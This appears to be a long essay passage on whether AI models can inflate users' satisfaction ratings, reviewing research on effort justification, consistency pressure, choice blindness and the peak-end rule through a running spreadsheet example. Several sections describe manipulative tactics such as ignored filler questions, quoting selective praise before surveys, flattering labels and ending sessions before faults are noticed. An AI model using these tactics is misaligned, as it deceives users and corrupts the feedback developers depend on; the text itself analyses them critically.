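Effort doesn't have to be unpleasant to raise the value of its result. In 2012, Norton, Mochon and Ariely named people's tendency to overvalue what they make themselves the "IKEA effect". They reported that people would pay 63% more for furniture they had assembled than for the same furniture ready-made. The effect depended on people completing the work. If the same condition holds for spreadsheets, a user who believes the file is finished will overvalue it more than one who knows about the two remaining faults.

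The effect may extend to work that people do with AI. *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI* (Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 174 people in Germany created images with a generative AI system. Participants valued the images more when people had put more effort into making them. Extra work may also bring an image closer to what its maker had in mind, so participants could have valued these images more partly because they were better.

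People who work for an outcome may also become more attached to it before they know whether they will get it. In *Work More, Then Feel More*, people who had put more effort into an advertising slogan expected to be happier if it won a contest (an average rating of 6.28, compared with 4.76 for those who had put in less). They didn't rate the task as significantly harder than the others did. But they were predicting how happy they would be if they won, and people can be wrong about how they will feel.

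### Longer prompts and slower buttons

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, studied how much people feel that AI-written text belongs to them. They asked 31 people to produce stories of 150 to 200 words in four ways. In three, participants wrote a prompt (instructions for the AI model) of a required length, and in the fourth they wrote the story themselves.

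| How the story was written | Ownership (1–7) | Mental demand (1–7) | Similarity of prompt to story (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 | 1.61 | 0.27 |
| AI, prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | 2.68 | 0.43 |
| AI, prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 3.90 | 0.59 |
| Participant alone | 6.29 | 4.10 | same text |

People who wrote longer prompts worked harder and felt more ownership. But their stories also contained more of their own ideas, so the stronger feeling was at least partly accurate. In a second experiment, with 34 new participants, Joshi and Vogel raised the minimum prompt length from 150 words to 175 and then 200. Ownership stayed level (4.69, 4.70 and 4.54), but similarity, mental demand and effort didn't rise meaningfully either, so the results don't show whether ownership had come from the work or from the content.

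A follow-up study comes closer to answering this question because some of the work it required was useless. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, had 29 people write prompts first with an ordinary submit button and then with two awkward alternatives. One was a button they had to hold down for up to a minute, and the other was a slider they had to move up and down as many as 225 times. Writing a longer prompt reduced the holding or sliding, and a 150-word prompt eliminated it.

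Median ownership, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 28 with the ordinary button, 41 with the slow button and 47.5 with the slider. Median frustration was 1, 10 and 6, respectively. Median prompt length also rose, from 15 words to 35 and 49, but ownership was only weakly correlated with length (0.28) and more strongly with mental demand (0.50). One participant felt "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". This is close to pure effort justification, since moving a slider adds nothing to a story.

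However, everyone used the ordinary button first, so ownership may have risen partly because participants were getting used to the task. In a second experiment, 30 other people used the same controls and also saw suggestions for extending their prompts. With the awkward controls, they wrote prompts over 100 words longer than the first group's but didn't feel significantly more ownership. Typing more is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though ownership may have plateaued again.

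Joshi and Vogel recommend this friction for the writers' benefit, and many writers want a story to feel like their own. They also warn that people who lose this feeling may stop using AI writing systems, so a company could adopt the slow button to keep its customers. It's less clear that ownership would improve ratings of the assistant. Participants felt the most ownership when they wrote alone, and people who feel a story is theirs may credit themselves for it. None of these ownership questions measured whether participants were glad to have used the AI.

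### Conversations with more questions

Huang, Lin and colleagues did ask about satisfaction with the assistant in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024). They had 24 people question two chatbots built on GPT-4. One answered immediately, while the other first asked three, five or seven questions of its own. Some of the participants' questions were ones that earlier raters had judged well suited to conversation, such as what to do when you feel lost in life. Others needed little discussion, such as where to watch a particular series. Crowd workers who hadn't taken part then read the conversations and rated how helpful the assistant had been.

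| Average rating (1–5) | Direct answer | 3 questions | 5 questions | 7 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction, conversational topics | 3.64 | 3.44 | 3.57 | 4.33 |
| User satisfaction, other topics | 4.36 | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.17 |
| Crowd workers' helpfulness rating, conversational topics | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4.08 | 3.89 |

On conversational topics, users were most satisfied after seven questions, even though they leaned towards thinking seven was too many. The crowd workers saw no matching improvement. Effort justification would produce this pattern, since only the users had done any work. But better answers explain the users' ratings at least as well, because the chatbot based its final answer on what users had told it. Someone who feels lost in life and has explained their circumstances can get advice that suits them, and a stranger reading the exchange may not recognise how well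 it fits.

The sample is also too small to support strong conclusions. The highest average came from 12 conversations, and its difference from the direct answers was barely significant (p = 0.041) in a study that made many comparisons. A more informative experiment would have the chatbot ask everyone the same seven questions but ignore half of the users' replies. If the users whose replies were ignored were also more satisfied than people who got a direct answer, better advice couldn't be the reason.

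### Work that the assistant displays

An assistant can also make its own effort visible while the user does nothing. In 2011, Buell and Norton described a "labor illusion", in which people value a service more when they can see it working for them, even if they wait longer. An assistant might show a progress bar and a list of the formulas it is checking, or display its reasoning as it works. The user has no effort of their own to justify, so if they value the help more, it must be because of what they infer about the assistant, such as that it was careful.

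Such an inference can be correct. If the assistant did check every formula, the display helps the user judge how far to trust the file. But if it finished in two seconds and then ran a progress bar for another 30, the display misleads the user and wastes their time. Joshi and Vogel's slow button also makes people wait, but it doesn't test the effect of displayed effort, because the person has to keep holding the button down and doesn't see the AI doing any work. To measure how displayed effort affects ratings of an assistant, researchers would have to give everyone the same answer after the same wait and vary only the display.

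### Ten needless questions

Suppose that before touching the spreadsheet, the assistant asks the user ten questions, such as how long they have kept a budget, which colours they prefer, and whether they like working with numbers. The user spends ten minutes answering. The assistant ignores the answers and repairs the total as it would have anyway.

This fits the definition of a lever only loosely, because the user is worse off. In the earlier calculation of experienced utility, ten more minutes of mild irritation lower the sum from −20 to −30. Suppose the wasted time also takes 0.3 points off the benefit, so a fully informed user would rate the session 2.7 instead of 3. If effort justification adds 0.2 points to the remembered value, the user's rating depends on how much of the annoyance they still count when the survey arrives.

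| When the user answers | Annoyance still counted | Gain from effort | Rating | Informed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the session | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| A week later | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

On these invented numbers, needless questions lower the immediate rating and raise the later one, so a developer who looked only at the later rating would count them as an improvement. This result depends on the annoyance fading faster than the gain. There is little evidence that it does, because participants in the experiments by Joshi and Vogel and by Huang and colleagues gave their ratings during the same session. The effect of effort did grow over months in Axsom and Cooper's study, but they measured weight, which can keep changing as eating habits change. An opinion of a spreadsheet may not build up in the same way.

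The tactic may also produce no gain. Ten dull questions are closer to Aronson and Mills's mild initiation, which had no detectable effect, than to the severe one. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that ten or more questions made the sessions too long and tired the participants. A broken formula also resembles the topics that needed little discussion, on which users were slightly less satisfied after answering questions than after getting a direct answer. A user who notices that the assistant ignored their replies has an obvious reason to blame it for the wasted time, so the tactic depends on giving users the false impression that the questions are necessary.

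This user will most likely give a slightly lower rating. The risk of an inflated rating is greater when people are making something personal, such as a story or an image, because extra work can feel like involvement and they can't easily check whether it improved the result.

### Questions worth answering

The assistant would have found both remaining faults by asking the spreadsheet user, "Do you pay the insurance once a year?" and "Which month's income should the savings come from?" A question is worth the user's time if at least one plausible answer would change what the assistant does next, and the assistant can briefly explain why it is asking. If all three faults are gone after two minutes of answering questions, the user has good reason to give a higher rating. Effort justification might raise the rating a little more, but the assistant didn't create the work for that purpose.

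Users can also learn from the effort. The assistant could show the user how to see which rows a total includes, then let them find the mistake in the insurance row themselves. This takes longer than fixing it silently, but the user may be able to fix the budget alone next year. It is only worth doing if the user wants to learn. Someone who needs the budget finished before a meeting is better off with a quick fix, even if the lesson would have made them prouder of the spreadsheet.

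## Do early expressions of approval pull the later verdict up?

Forty minutes into the spreadsheet session, the grand total comes out right. The assistant asks, "Was that helpful?" and the user, who hasn't noticed the two remaining faults, types, "Brilliant, thank you!" By the time the survey arrives a week later, the user has found both faults and would answer 3 if they had never typed the compliment.

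The compliment could raise that answer in two ways. If the user comes to believe the compliment, V rises in the endorsement formula. If they don't believe it but would rather not contradict themselves, P rises. The difference matters to a developer because an anonymous survey might reduce the pressure but can't correct a belief.

### Bem's theory of self-perception

Daryl Bem proposed in his self-perception theory (1967, expanded in 1972) that people partly infer their own attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, much as an observer would. Someone who isn't sure whether they like brown bread may conclude that they do because they are always eating it. Bem thought this happens mainly when a person's inner evidence is weak or ambiguous.

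The theory explains Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment without assuming that the students felt any discomfort. An observer who hears a student praise a dull task for $20 can attribute the praise to the money. If the student received only $1, the observer would conclude that he probably enjoyed the task. According to Bem, the students drew the same conclusion about themselves. To show that this inference was enough to explain the results, he described the experiment to other students and asked them to guess how one participant had rated the tasks. They guessed about +0.5 if he had received $1, −2.0 if he had received $20, and −1.6 if he had told no lie. The students who guessed had not lied themselves, so they had no dissonance to reduce.

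Critics objected that participants, unlike Bem's observers, knew what they had originally thought of the tasks. Bem and McConnell answered in 1970 with an experiment in which students wrote essays against their own opinion and then tried to recall what that opinion had been. The students remembered it as closer to their new view than it was. If users' memories work this way, someone who types "Brilliant" can't reliably check it a week later against what they thought at the time.

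For a while psychologists tried to find an experiment that would decide between Bem and Festinger, but each theory could accommodate most results predicted by the other. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that both were right about different cases. Everyone has a range of positions they find acceptable on an issue, even if they prefer one, and a range they reject. In their account, self-perception explains attitude change when people endorse an acceptable position, and dissonance explains it when they endorse one they reject.

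The researchers gave some participants something in the room to blame for any tension they felt, so that they would have no reason to relieve it by changing their opinion. Of these participants, those who had endorsed a position they rejected changed their attitudes no more than people who had little choice about what to endorse. Those who had endorsed a position they found acceptable did change more, so discomfort doesn't seem to have caused their change.

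On this account, Bem's theory applies to the spreadsheet user. "Brilliant" is stronger than what they would have written unprompted, but someone who has just seen their total come out right could easily accept it. Dissonance would apply to a user who thought the session was a waste of time and praised it anyway.

Ronis and Greenwald disputed the division, and Fazio and colleagues replied in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) that neither theory alone could explain all the existing results. A more serious problem is that the 1977 experiment measured attitude change against a low-choice group, and the later replication in 39 laboratories found no difference on that comparison. The replication used a position most students rejected, so it doesn't directly test the half of the proposal based on Bem's theory, but it does make the 1977 experiment, a single small study, less convincing.

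Other evidence for self-perception doesn't depend on choice. In 1975, Salancik and Conway asked students whether they did various religious things either "on occasion" or "frequently". Students reported more religious acts when the wording was "on occasion", which is easier to agree with, and they then described themselves as more religious. Chaiken and Baldwin used the same method in 1981 with questions about the environment, and it affected only people whose attitudes were loosely formed to begin with. Most people probably don't have a well-formed opinion of one session with an assistant, so the effect may well apply there, at least until they find an error in the assistant's work.

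### Agreeing to a small request first

Consistency pressure is the pull to make a later statement or act agree with an earlier one. The best-known evidence is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported it in 1966. In their first experiment, a man claiming to represent a consumers' group phoned women in Palo Alto, California. He called again three days later to ask whether five or six men could spend two hours in each woman's home, counting and classifying her household products.

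| First call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Caller described the group and its survey but asked for nothing | 27.8% |
| Caller asked her to answer some questions but never put them to her | 33.3% |
| Caller asked her to answer some questions and then put them to her | 52.8% |

Answering the questions had a much larger effect than agreeing to answer them. If this carries over to AI assistants, a user who writes a few sentences of praise will feel more bound by it than one who only agrees to write some.

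Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* notes a detail that many retellings omit: Freedman and Fraser's percentages include everyone they approached the first time, even those who refused. Counting everyone matters because women who say yes to a stranger's survey were probably readier to say yes to the visit as well. About two thirds of the women agreed to answer the questions, and none of those who refused later accepted the visit, so nearly 80% of those who answered (52.8% divided by two thirds) accepted it. Comparing that figure with the 22% in the control group would probably overstate the effect of the first request. A developer could make the same mistake with an assistant's logs by concluding that saying thank you raises later ratings. If users who thank the assistant during a session also rate it higher a week later, the most likely reason is that it helped them more.

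In Freedman and Fraser's second and more famous experiment, researchers asked residents to display a three-inch safe-driving sign, display a similar sign about keeping California beautiful, or sign a petition on one of the two subjects. Two weeks later, different researchers asked whether they could put up a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front garden. Fewer than 20% of people who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those asked to display the small driving sign and about 47% in each of the other groups. Even the petition about scenery raised agreement, though it gave people no reason to want a driving sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to one such request may start to see themselves as people who help good causes, which is close to what Bem proposed a year later.

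Later researchers found much smaller effects. In meta-analyses from the 1980s, the average correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one was between 0.1 and 0.2. A correlation of 0.15 is roughly equivalent to 58 people in 100 agreeing after the small request, compared with 42 in 100 without it. Beaman and colleagues (1983) found that nearly half of the studies in their meta-analysis showed no effect or the opposite effect.

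Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Compliance also fell over the decade. They attribute the results to the procedure's closeness to everyday life, which presumably makes it sensitive to how people regard calls from strangers. Very few people today would let half a dozen unknown men search their cupboards, whatever they had agreed to beforehand. The failure is therefore rather weak evidence about a request as small as a good rating.

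Who makes the second request, and when, also matters. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or someone new make the larger request, either immediately or two days later. Participants were more likely to agree than a control group except when the same person asked again immediately. In that condition they were less likely to agree, perhaps because they felt they had already done their share. An assistant that follows "Was that helpful?" with a request for a five-star rating is close to this condition. A survey the company sends a week later resembles the conditions in which the technique worked.

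Refusing a request has the opposite effect. In a field experiment in *To comply or not comply*, callers asked some people to answer 8 questions, which almost anyone would do, and others to answer 50, which almost nobody would. A different organisation later asked them all to answer 30. Those who had accepted the small request complied more often than people who had received no earlier call, and those who had refused the large one complied less often. Self-perception theory predicts both results. If approval works in the same way, a user who answers "Not really" to "Was that helpful?" will later give a lower rating than if nobody had asked, so an assistant would get higher ratings by asking only when it expects a yes.

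These experiments all measured whether people granted a favour, not what they thought of the person requesting it. They therefore give a reason to expect some effect on a rating, but no estimate of its size.

### Remembering what one told someone else

People often describe a session to someone else, such as a partner who also uses the budget. In 1978, Tory Higgins and William Rholes had students read about a man whose behaviour could be seen as, for example, either persistent or stubborn. The students then wrote a description of him for someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. They shaded their descriptions to suit the recipient, and afterwards their own memory of the text and opinion of the man shifted towards what they had written. The shift was greater after a delay. Students who knew about the recipient but never wrote a description didn't show it, so something about producing the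 message must have caused it. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect.

The effect seems to depend on whether people treat the listener as a good source of opinions. Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and Stephan Groll reported in 2005 that German students adapted their descriptions to both German and Turkish listeners, but their memories shifted only when the listener was German. In later experiments, people who adapted their message to earn money also showed no memory shift, much like Festinger and Carlsmith's $20 group.

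To change what users remember, an assistant would therefore do better to invite an unpaid testimonial than to offer a discount for one. Asking the spreadsheet user "Could you tell other people with messy budgets what worked for you?" gives them a sympathetic audience and a reason to write about the total and leave out the savings column. A week later, they may recall the testimonial more easily than the session. A reflexive "thanks" probably has much less effect, because it describes nothing and the user knows they typed it out of habit.

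### Defending an answer one never gave

Several assistants now keep notes on past conversations and can refer to them later. These notes may be wrong, and experiments on choice blindness suggest that users would often fail to object to the errors. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected only about a quarter of the swaps, even counting suspicions voiced afterwards. On the other swapped trials, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the wrong face had.

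The method also works with opinions. In 2012, Hall and colleagues gave people a questionnaire about moral issues and, after they answered, secretly reversed the meaning of two statements. When participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed position as their own, and many argued for it.

Some of these people may have noticed and kept quiet to avoid embarrassing the researcher. But a 2018 experiment by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues suggests that politeness doesn't fully explain their answers. The researchers altered participants' stated views on political issues, then asked some to confirm their answers and others to explain them as well. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues a week later, their attitudes had shifted toward the false answers, and considerably further if they had given reasons. The same pattern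 appeared in a second experiment with 232 people.

Suppose the spreadsheet user had typed only "OK, total works now", but the assistant's notes recorded that they were delighted. At the start of the next session, the assistant writes, "You were delighted with how we fixed your budget. What helped most?" Strandberg's evidence suggests that a fair number of users would accept this description, and that those who answered the question would change their opinion most. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a program that shortens a long conversation to one line can easily drop a remark like "but the savings still look odd". The user can open the spreadsheet and see the mistake, a protection that people in the experiments lacked.

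### From praise to a rating

The techniques available to an assistant differ in whether they mostly change what the user believes or what the user is willing to report.

| What the assistant does | Term most likely to rise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asks "Was that helpful?" just after the total comes right | V, slightly | The user infers from their own reply that the help was good |
| Invites a testimonial | V | The user describes the good parts and remembers the description |
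| Quotes past praise just before the survey | P, perhaps V | A 3 would now contradict the user's own words |
| Calls the user "someone who works well with AI" | P, perhaps V | A low rating would clash with a flattering description |

The last of these relies on a label given by someone else. In 1975, Richard Miller and colleagues found that schoolchildren whose teachers told them they were tidy dropped less litter than children whose teachers told them they ought to be. Results with adults are less consistent. A well-known study claimed that people vote more if a survey asks about "being a voter" instead of "voting", but a larger field experiment did not find this effect. The label might also fail because a user who believes they are good at working with AI may credit themselves for the repaired total.

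Quoting praise before a survey shows how V and P can combine. Suppose that typing "Brilliant" has raised the value the user remembers by 0.2 points. The survey then opens with, "Last week you called this session brilliant. Are you glad you used it?" and the reminder adds 0.5 points of pressure. The user's answer averages

E = 3 + (3.2 − 3) + 0.5 = 3.7

These figures are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones. The assistant could ask a random half of users for their opinion after a repair, and the survey could quote the reply to a random half of those who gave one. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the question matters, and comparing the second two would show how much the quotation matters. Even then, some of the 0.5 might not come from pressure, since the quotation accurately reminds users who had forgotten the repair.

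No published experiment appears to have tested this with a chatbot. The closest evidence from ordinary business is a 2017 study by Sterling Bone and colleagues, in which a retail chain began some of its customer surveys by asking people to write about what had gone well. Those customers spent about 8% more over the following year than customers who weren't asked. That is a long-lasting effect for a single question, but spending isn't the same as satisfaction.

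The closest evidence from AI concerns opinions of social media rather than of the assistant. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. People wrote more in favour of that side and then leaned towards it in a survey. They may have come to believe what they had written, or the assistant's suggestions may have persuaded them directly. Either effect would matter for an interface that offers ready-made replies, like OpenAI's "This was helpful" button, because the company chooses the words users use to approve of its product.

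Early praise probably raises later ratings a little, mainly among users without a firm opinion. The evidence is weaker that the effect is large, or that it lasts after a user has spent a week working with, for example, a spreadsheet that has visible errors.

### Neutral questions and full records

An assistant often has good reason to ask the user a question after a repair. If it asks "Does the total now match your bank statement?", the answer shows whether the job is done, and the user can say yes without judging the assistant. Asking "Was that helpful?" gets a compliment or a complaint that gives the assistant little to act on.

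If the developer wants to know how sessions feel, the assistant can ask at a random moment, with wording that makes a negative answer as easy as a positive one. The spreadsheet user was satisfied for only 10 of the 50 minutes, so they would be satisfied at a random moment one time in five, but nearly always just after the repair. A randomly timed question can still affect the later survey. If a yes raises the later rating by 0.2 points and a no lowers it by 0.2, random questions change it by 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.12 points on average. The developer can limit this effect by asking only a few users, and their replies give a fairer sample of the session than their memories a week later.

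Assistants that keep notes can also remind users of what they said without picking out only the praise. For example, an assistant could say, "Last week you called the total fix brilliant, and later you wrote that the insurance row was still wrong." This leaves the user free to give any rating and reminds them of a fault the assistant can now repair. The note should quote the user's own words and let them read the original exchange. Asking users to approve a paraphrase is a weaker safeguard, because many of Strandberg's participants approved the opposite of what they had said.

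## How much weight does the end of a session carry in later ratings?

A warm farewell in the last minute of the 50-minute spreadsheet session puts the user in a slightly better mood. According to the peak-end rule, that mood could strongly affect how the user rates the session a week later, because it comes at the end. The rule comes mostly from research on pain and discomfort, and psychologists disagree about how far it extends to other experiences.

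### Cold water

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to about 15 °C. Most of them found the extra 30 seconds less painful, though still unpleasant. When asked to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more.

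The students had also reported their discomfort from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra 30 seconds, and 17 of those chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, only five chose it. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the moment-by-moment reports, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

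Forgetting doesn't fully explain these choices. Just over half of the original 32 students correctly reported that the long trial had lasted longer, and the researchers concluded that most could recall this but didn't use it when choosing. One student compared the two durations and muttered that the choice didn't seem to make much sense.

### The rule as a formula

In its simplest form, the rule gives equal weight to the most intense moment and the end:

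remembered experience = (peak + end) / 2

The formula doesn't include the length of the experience, which is why psychologists also speak of duration neglect. In an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the longer series contains more discomfort in total (19 compared with 15). The formula gives 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter one. Such judgments violate what Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) considered almost a principle of logic, that more misery makes an experience worse.

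Suppose the spreadsheet user rated how pleasant the session felt, from 1 to 5, at four moments. They gave a 2 after 10 minutes, a 2 after 25 minutes, a 4 after 40 minutes, when the total came out right, and a 2 at the end, when the satisfaction had worn off. If the assistant then added a pleasant final minute, the user would give a fifth rating of 4.

| Ratings | Peak | End | Peak-end prediction | Average over the whole time |
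|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4, 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.40 |
| 2, 2, 4, 2, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.43 |

The last column assumes 40 minutes at 2 and 10 minutes at 4, as in the original session. The extra minute raises the average by 0.03 points but the peak-end prediction by a full point.

The survey asks whether the user is glad they used the assistant, which depends on more than how the session felt. If remembered feeling makes up a fifth of V, the value the user remembers getting, the goodbye raises V by 0.2 points and the average answer from 3 to 3.2. (The fifth is a guess.)

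The formula also predicts a rating of 4 if the assistant skips the goodbye and proposes finishing as soon as the total is correct, which makes the ratings 2, 2, 4. With this tactic, the user leaves at the best moment, before anyone has looked at the insurance row.

### Colonoscopies

In a 1996 study, Redelmeier and Kahneman tested the peak-end rule on 154 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Patients' later judgments of the total pain were closely related to the pain at its worst and during the last three minutes. The colonoscopies took from 4 to 69 minutes, but patients didn't remember the long ones as particularly bad.

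That study couldn't show that a gentler ending improves the memory, since a painful ending may be a sign of a painful procedure. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but hurts less than what comes before. Doctors didn't learn which patients would get this ending until the final stage, so they couldn't treat the groups differently earlier.

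| | Usual ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The extended ending lowered remembered discomfort by half a point, an effect of about d = 0.2. The difference in return rates was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' history, the reason for the examination and its findings.

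Putting the trial's averages into the peak-end formula gives 5.3 for the usual ending and 4.85 for the extended one, a drop of 0.45. If patients had judged by their average pain, the drop would have been 0.2. The observed drop of 0.5 is closer to the peak-end prediction, but its margin of error, about 0.1 to 0.9, includes both predictions. Patients' memories also correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain alone (0.44) or the final pain alone (0.33). The trial is good evidence that a milder ending can improve a memory, but it doesn't establish that people ignore everything between the peak and the end.

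### Is the end overweighted?

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes. The peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with people's later evaluations (95% CI 0.49 to 0.66), which is large for psychology. The peak and end predicted evaluations better than the beginning or the least intense moment did, and duration had almost no effect. However, the average of the whole experience predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end.

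This comparison matters because good sessions tend to have good best moments and good endings. Even if every user judged a session by its average, the peak and the end would still correlate strongly with the ratings. The correlation of 0.58 therefore shows that the peak and the end summarize an experience well, but not how much a user's rating would rise if an assistant improved only the ending.

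Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis questioned the end effect in 2016. They reproduced results that seem to support it but found evidence that other processes produced them, and concluded that a moment doesn't gain extra weight simply by coming last.

An ending might still matter partly because it often reveals how things turned out. Kahneman and colleagues similarly acknowledged that people may not count the pleasure of hoping for a good result if they end up disappointed. At the end of a spreadsheet session, the user usually knows more about whether the file works, so it would be reasonable to give that stage more weight. If endings matter mainly for what they reveal, a friendly sign-off should raise the rating much less than a formula that finally works, because the sign-off tells the user nothing about the result.

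*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule in everyday life. For four weeks, 1,889 people reported several times a day how happy they felt, then answered questions about their happiness overall. The researchers estimated how much weight the best and last reports carried in the overall answers after accounting for the average report. The weights below are standardised, so a weight of 0.14 for the last report means that a person whose last report was one standard deviation higher gave an overall answer 0.14 standard deviations higher.

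| Later question | Weight of the average | Weight of the best report | Weight of the last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In general, I feel happy" | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Happiness over the past four weeks | 0.47 | 0.02 (n.s.) | 0.10 |
| Your average response over the four weeks | 0.67 | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.04 (n.s.) |

In the table, n.s. marks weights that weren't statistically significant. On the general question, the best and last moments each had extra influence, but together they raised the share of variation explained only from 45.7% to 48.1%. When Scharbert and colleagues asked people to estimate their average response, no single moment had a detectable extra effect. About 400 people answered each of the more specific questions, so the differences between the rows are less certain than they look in the table. The result still suggests that a goodbye would influence answers to "How useful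 was the assistant over the whole session?" less than answers to "Are you glad you used it?"

Studies of mental work are more relevant to a spreadsheet session than studies of general happiness. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that the average, peak and final levels during a demanding task each helped predict how much effort and discomfort people remembered, independently of the other two. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, 47 people did an exercise test that ended with two easier minutes. Their breathlessness at the end did not predict what they recalled any better than their peak breathlessness alone.

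The peak-end rule may be weakest for mild experiences. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* points out that the classic demonstrations used ice water, invasive examinations and labour pain. It cites a study of ordinary days in three national samples, in which a day's average experience best predicted how people later judged it and the ending made little difference. A session spent on a household budget is closer in intensity to an ordinary day than to an invasive examination. There is also evidence for the rule outside physical pain, but the experiment in *All's Bad That Ends Bad* (Müller, Witteman and colleagues, 2019), for example, still used an intense experience, a clip from a horror film.

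### Sweets

In most of these studies, researchers tried to make an unpleasant experience end less badly, whereas a goodbye adds something mildly pleasant. In 2008, Do, Rupert and Wolford reported that trick-or-treating children were less happy with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone, which the peak-end rule would explain by the gum making the ending worse.

*No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (Mah and Bernstein, 2019) reports three experiments, with 988 people aged 2 to 97, that failed to reproduce this effect. In the first, people who received only a Mars bar rated their happiness with it at 5.72 out of 7 on average, and those who received a Mars bar and then a lollipop gave 5.76. The data were 12 times more likely if there was no peak-end effect than if there was one. Mah and Bernstein also calculated that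 the original sweets experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

Receiving two sweets takes a few seconds, and people rated them immediately, so the study is a poor model of a 50-minute session. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the last event, whether pleasant or less pleasant, always dominates a judgment.

### The Tartan chatbot's goodbye

Tartan, a 2018 chatbot, provides a more direct case. A Carnegie Mellon University team built it for the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams building chatbots for casual conversation on Amazon's Alexa speakers. Users rated conversations from 1 to 5. The rules required the bot to end the conversation immediately when Amazon's software detected that the user wanted to leave, but Larionov, Kaden and colleagues (2018), in *Tartan*, found that users often had difficulty leaving.

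The team therefore added a goodbye script. When the bot detected signs that a user wanted to stop, it asked, "Would you like to stop?" and offered a few pleasantries before ending the conversation. Amazon's software still cut off other conversations without a goodbye. Users rated the conversations that ended with the script 11% higher than those that were cut off.

Larionov and colleagues, who designed the script, considered the two sets of conversations otherwise indistinguishable, so they attributed the difference to the script. But they didn't believe that it had improved the conversations. They suggested that users' opinions are "mercurial and ephemeral", and that ending on a positive tone made the whole conversation seem better and more natural.

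The evidence for this is weak because users' own words, rather than random assignment, determined which ending they got. Someone who snaps "Stop" is probably less content than someone who says they have to make dinner. A user annoyed by the script could perhaps also have cut it short with a firm "Stop", which would have moved a low rating into the other group.

Users' moods could also have differed between the groups. Those who said at the start that they felt great gave ratings over 1.4 points higher than those who said they were unhappy. But mood alone could explain the 11% difference only if the groups' moods differed a lot. If the average rating was about 3, an 11% difference is 0.33 points, so the share of happy rather than unhappy users would have had to be about 24 percentage points higher in the group that got the script.

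Some of the difference may also reflect a real benefit, because the script helped people leave a conversation they had been struggling to end. And since the alternative was a bot that suddenly went silent, the 11% could come more from people disliking the abrupt ending than from their liking the warm one.

The team also trained a model to predict ratings from the text of 15,576 conversations. Its typical error was 1.44 points using only the first half of a conversation, 1.24 using only the second half, and 1.04 using the whole. This fits the idea that later impressions matter more. But Larionov and colleagues pointed out that the first half was more structured, and that when a conversation goes so badly that the user leaves, the breakdown always falls in the second half.

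A developer could run a much better test on a current assistant by randomly assigning users to three equal groups. One group would get a warm goodbye, another a plain one, and the third the same warm words halfway through the session, followed by a plain goodbye. If warmth in the middle raised ratings a week later by as much as warmth at the end, users would be responding to friendliness in general rather than to how the session ended.

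### When a goodbye counts for too much

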